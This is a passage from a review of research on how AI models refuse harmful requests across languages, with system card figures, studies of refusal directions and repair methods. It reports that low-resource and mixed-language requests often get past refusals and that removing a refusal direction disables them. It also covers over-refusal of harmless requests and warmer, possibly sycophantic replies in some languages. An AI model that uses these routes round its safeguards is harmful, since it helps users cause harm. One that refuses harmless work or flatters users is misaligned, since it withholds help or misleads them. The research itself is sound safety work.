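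Many bilingual people mix languages in ordinary messages, and Lemofouet and colleagues point out that this is common in Africa. Tests that use only one language per request miss this. Llama failed to refuse 82% of harmful requests that mixed English and Yoruba, and 100% of those in Yoruba alone. Larger models have had the same weakness. In one study in the review, mixed-language requests succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 40% of the time against GPT-4.

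### A commercial model in West African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 in English and four West African languages. Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo each have tens of millions of speakers, and Igala has about 2 million. The model refused about 90% of the harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

Each language had only 14 requests, so a single request changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. The model refused about 5 requests in Igala, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 65%. If the true rates in English and Igala were the same, a difference as large as the one observed (13 refusals against 5) would occur less than 1% of the time. The difference between English and Yoruba, where the model refused about 8 requests, is less certain. Faruna notes that refusals fell roughly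 in line with how much text each language has online, but with so few requests, the order of the four languages could easily be due to chance.

Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. The English requests were blunt, whereas those in the other languages had a cultural framing that made the harm less obvious. Faruna says the model also refused requests framed this way at high rates in English, but gives no figures. The software also recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could have counted a longer refusal in Hausa as help. Faruna acknowledges this problem and recommends at least 50 requests per language and a classifier trained on human labels.

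The published scores for lost refusals don't match Faruna's formula either. For Igala, the formula gives 0.61, but the published score is 0.55, which is the difference between the two refusal rates. Still, Faruna describes a harmful answer in each of the four languages that the model did not give when asked in English. So not all the failures are measurement errors, though the exact rates are unreliable.

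### Recognising harm is not refusing it

Newer commercial models do well at a related task, labelling content as safe or unsafe. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on this task in 18 languages. Its multilingual tests did not measure whether the models would refuse the same requests from a user.

Ma and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well models labelled unsafe texts. The score combines the share of unsafe texts a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. For prompts about general kinds of harm, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in all 17 languages of that test. Of the five models, Doubao 1.8 varied most across languages, from 0.78 in Thai to 0.87 in English.

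These scores suggest that the models recognise harmful requests about equally well in Arabic, Hindi, Thai and English. But a model can recognise harm and still help with it. In the same report, Ma and colleagues separately tested jailbreaks. Under one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers to 97% of requests in English and 3% in Chinese, although its labelling scores were 0.87 in English and 0.82 in Chinese. This jailbreak result was an extreme case among 30 kinds of attack, so it is weak evidence of how Grok usually behaves in Chinese. But it shows that a model that labels harmful requests well can still fail to refuse them, even in one of the best-resourced languages.

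### What laboratories publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how the model handles harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. The table gives the share of answers that did not help with the harm, pooled across all seven languages.

| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
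|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions given to the model before the conversation. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the first column comes from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request but then add practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic graded strictly and counted these responses as failures.

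Pooled figures limit how much the seven languages can differ, though they don't show whether the languages are equal. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of requests. If each language had the same number of requests and every failure were in Hindi, the failure rate in Hindi would be only 3.3%. That is strong evidence of good behaviour in all seven languages. Without the system prompt, the same calculation gives a maximum of 37% for one language, so the pooled figure could hide a large gap. A developer who builds a product on Claude with a different system prompt would need the figures for each language.

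None of the seven languages is low-resource. Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in *Claude Fable 5.2*, but the September results don't cover either model in Igala or in Twi, a major language of Ghana.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports its main results on harmful requests and jailbreaks by type of harm. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, throughout the safety tests, and it was much more resistant to jailbreaks. The test conversations resemble difficult cases from real use, so they may well include many languages, but a rate for violence or self-harm can't show whether Astra did worse in one language than in others.

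Failures in a rare language can have little effect on a model's overall rate of policy violations. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. If Igala made up one conversation turn in a million and the model broke the policy in every one of them, the rate would rise by only 0.1 per 100,000. That increase would be too small to detect given the other sources of error in the forecast.

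### Does the gap close as models improve?

Smaller models refuse harmful requests less reliably in rarer languages, which may be because so few preference comparisons are in those languages. Results from larger models suggest that this gap is mainly found in small or old models and closes as models become more capable.

Swahili allows a rough comparison between smaller and larger models. Two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters failed to refuse about 95% of the Swahili requests in Minionese. The two larger models that Vij and colleagues tested in the joint exercise had fairly similar results in English and other languages, including Swahili, although jailbreaks remained a weak point. The requests and grading differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. But together with the results for Llama and Qwen in Europe, it makes a shrinking gap the better explanation for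 languages with a moderate amount of text.

That conclusion can't be extended to every language, because these studies mostly tested the rarest languages on small models and the newest models in major languages. LSR tested a fairly recent commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in very rare languages and found a large gap, but it used few requests and weak grading. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a fast, cheaper model from 2025. Neither its results nor a good result for Claude in Hindi can show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude would behave in Igala.

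Greater ability may not reduce the danger steadily either. If a model learns to write useful answers in Igala before its refusals carry over, the risk will rise before it falls. The experiment with English-only pairs also suggests that size has limits, since the 70-billion-parameter model ended with a wider gap between the two groups of languages than the 8-billion one. The amount of safety training in other languages probably explains part of the apparent effect of size. The systematic view is therefore partly right, because a model without such training can be fluent in a language and still refuse less reliably in it.

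### Refusing too much

A high refusal rate can also come from over-refusal. Suppose one model refuses 80% of harmful requests in Igbo and 5% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and 60% respectively. The second looks safer in a test that contains only harmful requests, but it would refuse most harmless requests from Igbo speakers, making it much less useful for sensitive subjects such as medicine and law.

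Much less data has been published on over-refusal than on harmful help. Anthropic tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of them and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. On claude.ai, the rates were 0.34% and 0.47%. If the requests were spread evenly over the languages, Fable 5.1's rate on claude.ai was at most 2.4% in each. Over-refusal is therefore very rare for this model in major languages. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models while handling harmful ones more safely, but its chart combines all languages.

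For rarer languages, most of the tests above can't detect whether a model also refuses harmless requests. LSR contains only harmful requests. Minionese pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and structure, which suits this purpose, but its success rates use only the harmful half. In RefusEU's training data, the preferred answer is always a refusal. After training, Krasnodębska and colleagues checked general knowledge, which barely changed, as well as fluency and correctness. None of these checks would reveal a model that had begun to refuse ordinary questions about medicines or weapons in Lithuanian. Models trained on such data also need to be tested with harmless requests on the same subjects, because their low rates of harmful help may come with more refusals of ordinary questions.

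### Harms that translated requests miss

A translated test contains only the harms its English-speaking writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study of gpt-oss-20b in Hausa, in which the model recommended toxic local products as safe for people and produced content that could amplify hate speech. The same model gave harmful help in response to no more than 2% of requests in any of RefusEU's 12 languages. The two findings are compatible because they concern different languages and kinds of harm.

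The Hausa case also shows that refusal isn't always the right behaviour. Someone who asks whether a poisonous local product is safe has made a reasonable request, and a good answer would warn them. Even a well-translated list of harmful requests wouldn't include that question. To write it, a tester has to know which products people use and which are poisonous.

Laws and social rules vary in the same way. Ma and colleagues used a second benchmark, ML-Bench, which covers 13 languages and draws its content from regulations and safety guidelines in countries where people speak them. The table compares the models' average F1 scores for labelling prompts.

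| Model | General harms | Region-specific rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The models scored almost the same on general harms, so a developer who tested only those would have seen little difference between them. But their scores on regional rules were far apart. When the models had to label answers instead of prompts, even GPT-5.2 scored only 0.65 on the regional rules, and Doubao 1.8 scored 0.22.

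Ma and colleagues' explanation for the low scores in Japanese and Hindi, that models do worse in languages with fewer resources, doesn't fit the results well. Japanese is a high-resource language, and all five models scored lower on prompts in French than in Turkish, which has fewer resources. Because each language has its own rules and test items, the French items may just be harder. The benchmark gives better evidence that most models have difficulty with local rules than with particular languages.

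Some newer benchmarks include requests written by native speakers. LinguaSafe has them in languages such as Malay and Bengali, and SEA-SafeguardBench covers harms specific to Southeast Asia. Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. LSR's requests were all written directly in the African languages, but they reflect one researcher's knowledge of four cultures. Faruna recommends that native speakers review them.

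## Why does refusal fail in a language the model understands, and can that be repaired?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful request made in Swahili to Mistral, an open model. Mistral gave the help requested, in correct and coherent Swahili. It plainly understood the request, so poor Swahili can't be why it failed to refuse.

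There are four main explanations for why a model fails to refuse a harmful request in a language it understands. It may not detect that the request is harmful. It may detect the harm but still not refuse. Its threshold for refusal may be set for English and too high for other languages. Or the tokenizer may split the text into so many small pieces that the model's internal representation of the request is distorted. The right repair depends on the cause. A model that doesn't detect harm in Yoruba has to learn to, while one whose threshold is too high may need only a small adjustment.

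Researchers have to look inside a model to tell these explanations apart, so they use open models. Most of those studied have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for systems such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

### Harm as a direction

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. To find out how a model represents harm, researchers take the same difference of averages as in activation steering, here between harmful and harmless prompts at one layer:

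r = average over harmful prompts − average over harmless prompts

The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along r. They can also remove the part of the activations along r, or add a multiple of r, and see whether the model's answers change.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that, in a wide range of open chat models, a single direction in each model's activations controls refusal. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

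Representing a request as harmful and refusing it are separate steps. Ifebi and colleagues build on 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, which found one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and another for refusal, at the markers that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Most research across languages separates the two steps less cleanly. Some researchers call r the refusal direction and others call it the harmfulness direction, although they calculate it in nearly the same way. In English, models refuse most harmful prompts and few harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt mixes harmfulness with refusal.

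### The refusal step works in many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether each language has its own refusal direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset. Removing the English direction made the models help with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing the direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well, and the models then typically complied with 90% or more of harmful requests. Adding a direction reduced compliance, and in Gemma 2 9B the English direction reduced it to zero in most languages.

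Yoruba was the exception, as adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%. Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was also the only language in the set that clearly counts as low-resource. Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

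| Language | Unchanged model | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

The English direction therefore has an effect even in languages where the model hardly ever refuses, but a direction calculated from Bashkir prompts doesn't have this effect in English. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction, the model still refused 94% of harmful requests in English. In Bashkir, removing it raised the refusal rate from 12% to 28%, when it should have lowered the rate.

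These results suggest that the refusal step can partly work in Bashkir, but harmful Bashkir prompts rarely trigger it. They don't show whether the model detects the harm, because adding the direction also causes refusals of harmless prompts.

### Does the model register the harm?

Wang and colleagues think that models often fail to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones outside English. When they plotted the activations, the harmful prompts the model had complied with lay between the harmful prompts it refused and the harmless ones. Shifting the activations of refused prompts towards that middle region made the model comply with 20% to 70% of them, and shifting the activations of the harmful prompts it had complied with the other way made it refuse nearly all of them.

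Wang and colleagues' numerical measure of separation supports this explanation less well, because it doesn't predict which language is less safe. On a scale where 1 means two perfectly separate groups, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that are tightly packed but still poorly separated.

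Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, make the strongest case that models usually represent a request's harmfulness even when they fail to refuse it. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated a single direction from ten high-resource languages combined, then used it to score prompts in the other languages. AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, including some where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests.

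Ifebi and colleagues found much the same in languages with a moderate amount of text. They trained a separate probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, for each language. In the top three of their four language tiers, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in all three models. The third tier includes Swahili, in which two of the models refused almost nothing.

The two studies' results conflict for the rarest languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, Ifebi and colleagues' probes fell close to chance in the later layers, and in Guaraní the harmful and harmless prompts hardly formed separate groups at any layer. Aziz and colleagues could still identify harmful Yoruba prompts using a direction derived from other languages. This is surprising, because a probe trained on Yoruba should normally do better.

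The choice of harmless prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Ifebi and colleagues matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length, such as replacing a request for a letter inciting violence against a group with a request for one encouraging peace and support. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so they differ from its harmful prompts in subject and style as well as harmfulness. A direction that separates these two sets could therefore rely partly on features unrelated to harm.

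Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two other safety benchmarks. With Gemma, the best classifier was right 93% and 90% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts, which quirks of one dataset would not easily explain. With Llama, a classifier using several directions reached only 77% and 71%, even with a target-language example to set its cut-off. The evidence that models register harm is therefore good for Gemma and for moderately resourced languages, but weaker for Llama and for languages like Zulu.

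### A threshold set for English

A harmful prompt can have a higher harm score than every harmless prompt in its language and still score too low for the model to refuse. Suppose a model refuses when the harm score exceeds 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, harmful prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about −2. The gap is the same in both languages, but the model would answer nearly all the harmful requests in Khmer.

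Aziz and colleagues found a shift like this in all three models. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. The researchers also had to add more of the direction before refusals in those languages peaked, and even then some prompts were not refused.

Ifebi and colleagues suggest that refusal fails because the direction that represents harm in some languages is far from the English one. They measured the angle between each language's harm direction and English's, where 0° means the same direction and 90° means no overlap. The angle was roughly 40° to 65° for major languages and 85° to 90° for the lowest tier. The cosine of the angle gives the share of a signal that lies along the English direction, which is 42% to 77% for the major languages and under 9% for the lowest tier. A mechanism that responds to the English direction would therefore receive very little of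 the harm signal from Yoruba or Zulu.

Oppong and colleagues reached a similar figure by another method. They had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and rewrite them to fit the local culture. They then calculated how much of the English direction survives in each language:

share retained = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English)

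The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A share of 100% would mean that harmful and harmless prompts in the other language lie as far apart along the English direction as English prompts do. At layer 16, Llama's share for Swahili was 27%. The share was under 10% in the other 11 combinations of language and model in the paper's main results, and in six of those it was negative for the translated questions.

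Cultural rewriting made little difference to these figures. The directions for translated and rewritten questions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, although subtracting the same harmless prompts from both makes them look more alike.

### Where the measurements conflict

A small positive share fits the threshold explanation, because harmful prompts could score consistently higher than harmless ones but by too little to trigger a refusal. A negative share doesn't fit, because it means harmful prompts scored lower on average. Oppong and colleagues got a share of −1% for Swahili in Qwen2.5, yet Aziz and colleagues could tell harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones in the same family of models.

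One possible reason is that the studies looked at different layers. Ivanova found that the English direction worked best at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction matched it best at layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. Measuring at one layer can therefore miss a signal that exists at another. This may matter for Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10. It probably matters less for Qwen, where they used layer 15 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16.

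In Qwen, the choice of direction is a more plausible explanation. The direction Aziz and colleagues derived from ten languages influenced the model's refusals more than one derived from English alone. The prompts also differed.

Oppong and colleagues' own results also support this. A probe they trained on English often rated harmful Swahili prompts as unsafe in Mistral, although the retained share was −7%, so the activations seem to contain some information about harm that comparing averages misses. They conclude that safety representations are mostly specific to each language, but their data fit equally well with a shared representation that one English direction captures badly. They describe their evidence as correlational, and nobody had explicitly trained these models for safety in African languages.

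### Text in too many pieces

Tokenisers, which divide text into tokens, are trained mainly on common languages, so they may keep an English word whole but split an Amharic one into many fragments. The model then has to combine the fragments into the word's meaning before it can assess the request, and the activations at the last token may carry less of that meaning.

Oppong and colleagues saw signs of this problem in Amharic, where models repeated the prompt or produced corrupted script. They say heavy splitting probably distorts their measurements, but they did not test how much.

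Ifebi and colleagues' spelling experiment gives some indirect evidence about how token splitting affects refusal. Aya Expanse 8B failed to refuse 14% of harmful requests in ordinary Korean and 98% when the same Korean words were written in Latin letters, which changes how they are split into tokens. The model has probably also seen much less Korean in Latin letters, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

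Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Amharic, one of the languages they studied. It also doesn't explain Mistral's Swahili answer, which was fluent.

The best-supported explanation for why refusal fails in languages such as Swahili is that the model's harm signal is too weak or points in the wrong direction. In Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, the signal itself may be of poor quality, in which case moving a threshold would help less.

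### Recalibration with a few examples

Aziz and colleagues use their diagnosis to design a repair that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They calculate a direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and train a classifier to recognise harm from a prompt's position along these directions. They set the classifier's cut-off using labelled prompts in the target language. If the classifier classifies a request as harmful, the system adds the shared direction to the model's activations while it writes; otherwise, it removes the direction, which should reduce over-refusal.

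This method needs only prompts labelled harmful or harmless, not comparisons between answers. One or two prompts of each kind often improved the classifier noticeably. The tests of actual refusals used 32 of each kind. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Model | Unchanged | Repair without target-language prompts | Repair with 32 prompts of each kind |
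|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Llama got worse until the researchers adjusted its cut-off for each language, as you would expect if the English cut-off was part of the problem. Across the three models, the full repair raised the refusal rate from 44% to 67% for harmful requests and from 10% to 13% for harmless ones. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed.

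Some results were poor, which the averages don't show. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests rose from 41% to 75%, but its refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 12% to 26%. In Amharic it still refused only 32% of harmful requests. An LLM judge counted the refusals, and a human check found that it slightly overcounted them.

In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered, so a better classifier would help. In Qwen, the classifier had detected the harm in 68% of such requests, and the model answered even though the system had added the direction. A badly placed threshold therefore does not fully explain Qwen's failures.

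Examples in one low-resource language can sometimes replace examples in another. Gemma's classifier did almost as well on a different low-resource language as on the one that supplied the examples, but Llama's did much worse. So with some models, a developer who has labelled prompts in Khmer but none in Sinhala could reasonably start with the Khmer prompts, but would still need a few Sinhala prompts to check the result.

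### Self-distillation from a strong language

Recalibration has to run every time the model answers, whereas self-distillation changes the model itself. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request only in, say, Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali, so it can draw on the refusals the model learned in English. Training keeps the teacher's parameters fixed and moves the student's predictions for each token closer to the teacher's.

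Most tokens in an answer have little to do with whether it is a refusal, so the method gives each token a weight:

weight = (1 − teacher's uncertainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's choice)

If the teacher is almost sure which token should begin a refusal, with an uncertainty of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the student gives that token a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student already gives it 95%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Weighting helped, but most of the improvement came from the distillation itself.

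The developer needs translated requests but no answers in any language. Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in ten languages on MultiJail. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with two other training methods for comparison. The failure rates include both unsafe and meaningless answers.

| Training | Failures, average of ten languages | Failures in Swahili | Failures in Bengali | Knowledge test |
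|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 69.5% | 14.0% | 48.2% |
| DPO | 8.4% | 53.3% | 1.6% | 41.5% |
| MPO | 11.8% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 47.9% |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 48.2% |

The Swahili result is the most impressive, because Swahili was not among the training languages. Performance on mathematics also held up.

For Qwen3 8B, the average failure rate fell from 21.7% to about 10%, but most of the improvement probably came from fewer meaningless answers rather than fewer unsafe ones. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on the same benchmark, counted only unsafe answers, and found a rate of 5.7% before any further training. In Swahili, 87% of the model's answers were meaningless. One version of self-distillation reduced its Swahili failures from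 95% to 64%, of which 57 points were meaningless answers and 7 were unsafe ones.

Llama's improvement is more convincing, since Qin and colleagues report that meaningless answers were negligible except from the Qwen models in Swahili. But Llama's improvement may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because Zhang and colleagues found that the untreated model gave unsafe answers to only 12.5% of requests.

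Self-distillation can pass on only what the model already does well in its strongest language. That language doesn't have to be English, since a Chinese teacher worked nearly as well as an English one with Qwen3. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal badly damaged the student, with Llama's score on the knowledge test falling from 48% to 19%. Qin and colleagues think the student learned a shortcut instead of the reasoning behind the refusal.

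Their main tests of side effects cover knowledge and mathematics, not over-refusal.

### Matching the reward gap

*MPO* (2025), short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, transfers preferences from a strong language to weaker ones. Like DPO, it calculates the reward gap, which is how much higher the model itself scores a safe answer than an unsafe one. If the gap is 4 in English, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the safe answer a 98% chance of being preferred. If it is 0.5 in Javanese, the chance is only 62%. MPO uses the gap in the model's dominant language as the training signal for the others.

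MPO relies on the clearer judgment in the dominant language because preference data in weaker languages are often of poor quality, for example through bad translation. The method needs no new human judgments, but it needs a safe and an unsafe answer to each request. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating such pairs for their experiments at $1,200.

In a comparison by Qin and colleagues, MPO reduced Llama's failures by almost half with little loss of general ability, whereas DPO made the model safer on average but lowered its knowledge score by nearly 7 points. MPO made Llama much safer in Swahili but less safe in Bengali, even though Bengali was one of the training languages. Qin and colleagues ran the comparison to test their own method, so an independent team might get a better result from MPO.

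### Consistency losses and direct edits

Some methods act on the model's internal representations during training. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a multilingual consistency loss by Bu and colleagues, which penalises the model when its representations of the same request in different languages point in different directions. The loss requires no answers in the target languages. If refusal fails because the direction that represents harm in Yoruba is nearly at right angles to the English one, the loss addresses the cause directly. It depends on the model understanding the request in both languages.

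Other methods edit the model without retraining it. In sparse weight editing, Liang and colleagues look for the small set of parameters that matter most for safety, then calculate a correction that shifts the model's representations of harmful requests in weak languages to match those in strong ones. Shin and Hwang copy whole layers from a model with good safety training into one that is good at a low-resource language. Soteria, by Banerjee and colleagues, changes only the attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to draw on) that contribute most to harmful answers in a given language.

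According to Lemofouet and colleagues, all three methods made models safer with little loss of other abilities. The review gives almost no figures for them, so they are hard to compare with recalibration or self-distillation.

Methods that skip training warrant some caution. When Qin and colleagues tried a steering method based on Wang and colleagues' refusal direction, the average failure rate on MultiJail rose slightly, from 21.2% to 22.4% in Llama and from 21.7% to 23.5% in Qwen3. Unlike Aziz and colleagues' repair, this method did not use a separate cut-off for each language.

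### When copying refusals makes a model less safe

Three models gave more unsafe answers after Zhang and colleagues tried what seems like the easiest repair, training them on refusals collected from a safer model. The safer model was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of MultiJail requests. Zhang's team sent it about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained the three smaller models to reproduce its answers.

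| Model | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The largest rise, 16.6 points, was in Gemma, a very small model. The increase for Llama could easily be due to chance. The rate also rose in larger models, by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B and 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B, but by less than 1 in Qwen3 14B.

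Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to o1-mini's more nuanced answers. An LLM judge classed 57% of the model's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. Some explain a controversial period of history or handle a role-play safely. A small model may learn from these to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where to stop.

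When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, Qwen and Llama became safer than they were at the start. Gemma still became more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer, so the boundary cases can't be the only cause. The filtered dataset was also much smaller, and less training may itself have done less damage.

After the training, Qwen gave about 10% fewer meaningless answers in Swahili, a language missing from the training data, but its unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. The model had become better at Swahili but no better at refusing in it. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite a study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training on entirely harmless text in a new language weakened a model's refusals.

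Filtering did not prevent the loss of other skills. After training on only simple refusals, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70% to 61%, and Gemma's and Qwen's fell by about 5 points each. The filter also removed the kind of careful answer a student would want when asking about the history of a war. Zhang and colleagues tested safety and mathematics, but not whether the safer models had begun to refuse such questions.

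## Do honesty and expressed values change with the language?

Most conversations don't include a request that a model should refuse. A user might want an opinion on a cover letter, or help deciding whether to move closer to an ageing parent. A good answer should be candid and considerate, and a model may be better at this in some languages than in others. These differences are harder to measure than refusals, because two good answers can differ in tone.

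### Claude's expressed values in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) covers 309,815 real conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on claude.ai.

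The researchers started from 3,307 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, that Claude had expressed in earlier conversations, and grouped them by hand into 339. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Without those controls, Claude could look warmer in Hindi just because more Hindi speakers had asked for comfort.

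The study then used a statistical method to find values that tend to appear together and arranged them along four axes. The table shows the languages in which Claude leaned furthest toward each end of each axis.

| Axis | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
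| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on two axes, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. Candour means being open about uncertainty and mistakes, while execution means producing a polished, confident answer. Claude was more polite and playful in Hindi and Arabic, and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

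The four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. The share that language explains could be much smaller. The other 85% lies outside the axes, so a change in how Claude expresses one particular value could fail to show up on them.

Anthropic's text ranks the languages but gives effect sizes only for the models. On average, Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth and Opus 4.6 leaned 0.10 towards rigour. If positions on the warmth–rigour axis follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a random Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time. The gap between two languages would have to be about 0.95 standard deviations for one to be warmer in three out of four such comparisons. Much smaller gaps would still be statistically reliable, because each language's average is based on about 15,500 conversations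 and has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The language differences are therefore unlikely to be chance, but users might not notice them in a single conversation.

Some of the difference may come from the labelling. Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models under study, could have labelled a routine polite phrase in Hindi as unusually warm. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but according to The Decoder, the company could not rule out some remaining language bias. Other models' manner also seems to depend on the language. *Selon cette nouvelle étude, les chatbots IA changent de "personnalité"* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) describes research on five models in which prompts in Mandarin brought out more openness.

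### One business plan in two languages

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. Suppose the plan is for a café and assumes that 60% of new customers will return every week, which is far too optimistic. The Russian reply might open with a question about where that figure came from. The Hindi reply might open with praise for the menu and location, followed by a suggestion to check the figure. Both users have learned about the flaw, but the Hindi speaker may think it is minor.

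The Hindi reply could also be sycophantic, leaving the flaw out or calling the figure realistic. Sycophantic or not, the reply would move Hindi towards warmth on Anthropic's axis, because the researchers recorded which values Claude expressed, not whether what it said was true. The study therefore shows a change in manner, but not how often users get less information as a result.

A direct test would use plans with known flaws. Bilingual readers could list the flaws each reply mentions to reveal omissions. Other readers, each shown only one reply, could then rate the plan to show whether the tone changed their rating.

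A small experiment suggests that a model's basic positions change less across languages than its manner does. In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) put 15 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, three times each, using human translators. In one question, a woman asked if it was her fault that her husband had hit her during an argument. The models told her in every language that it was not. Answers about gender equality also barely varied.

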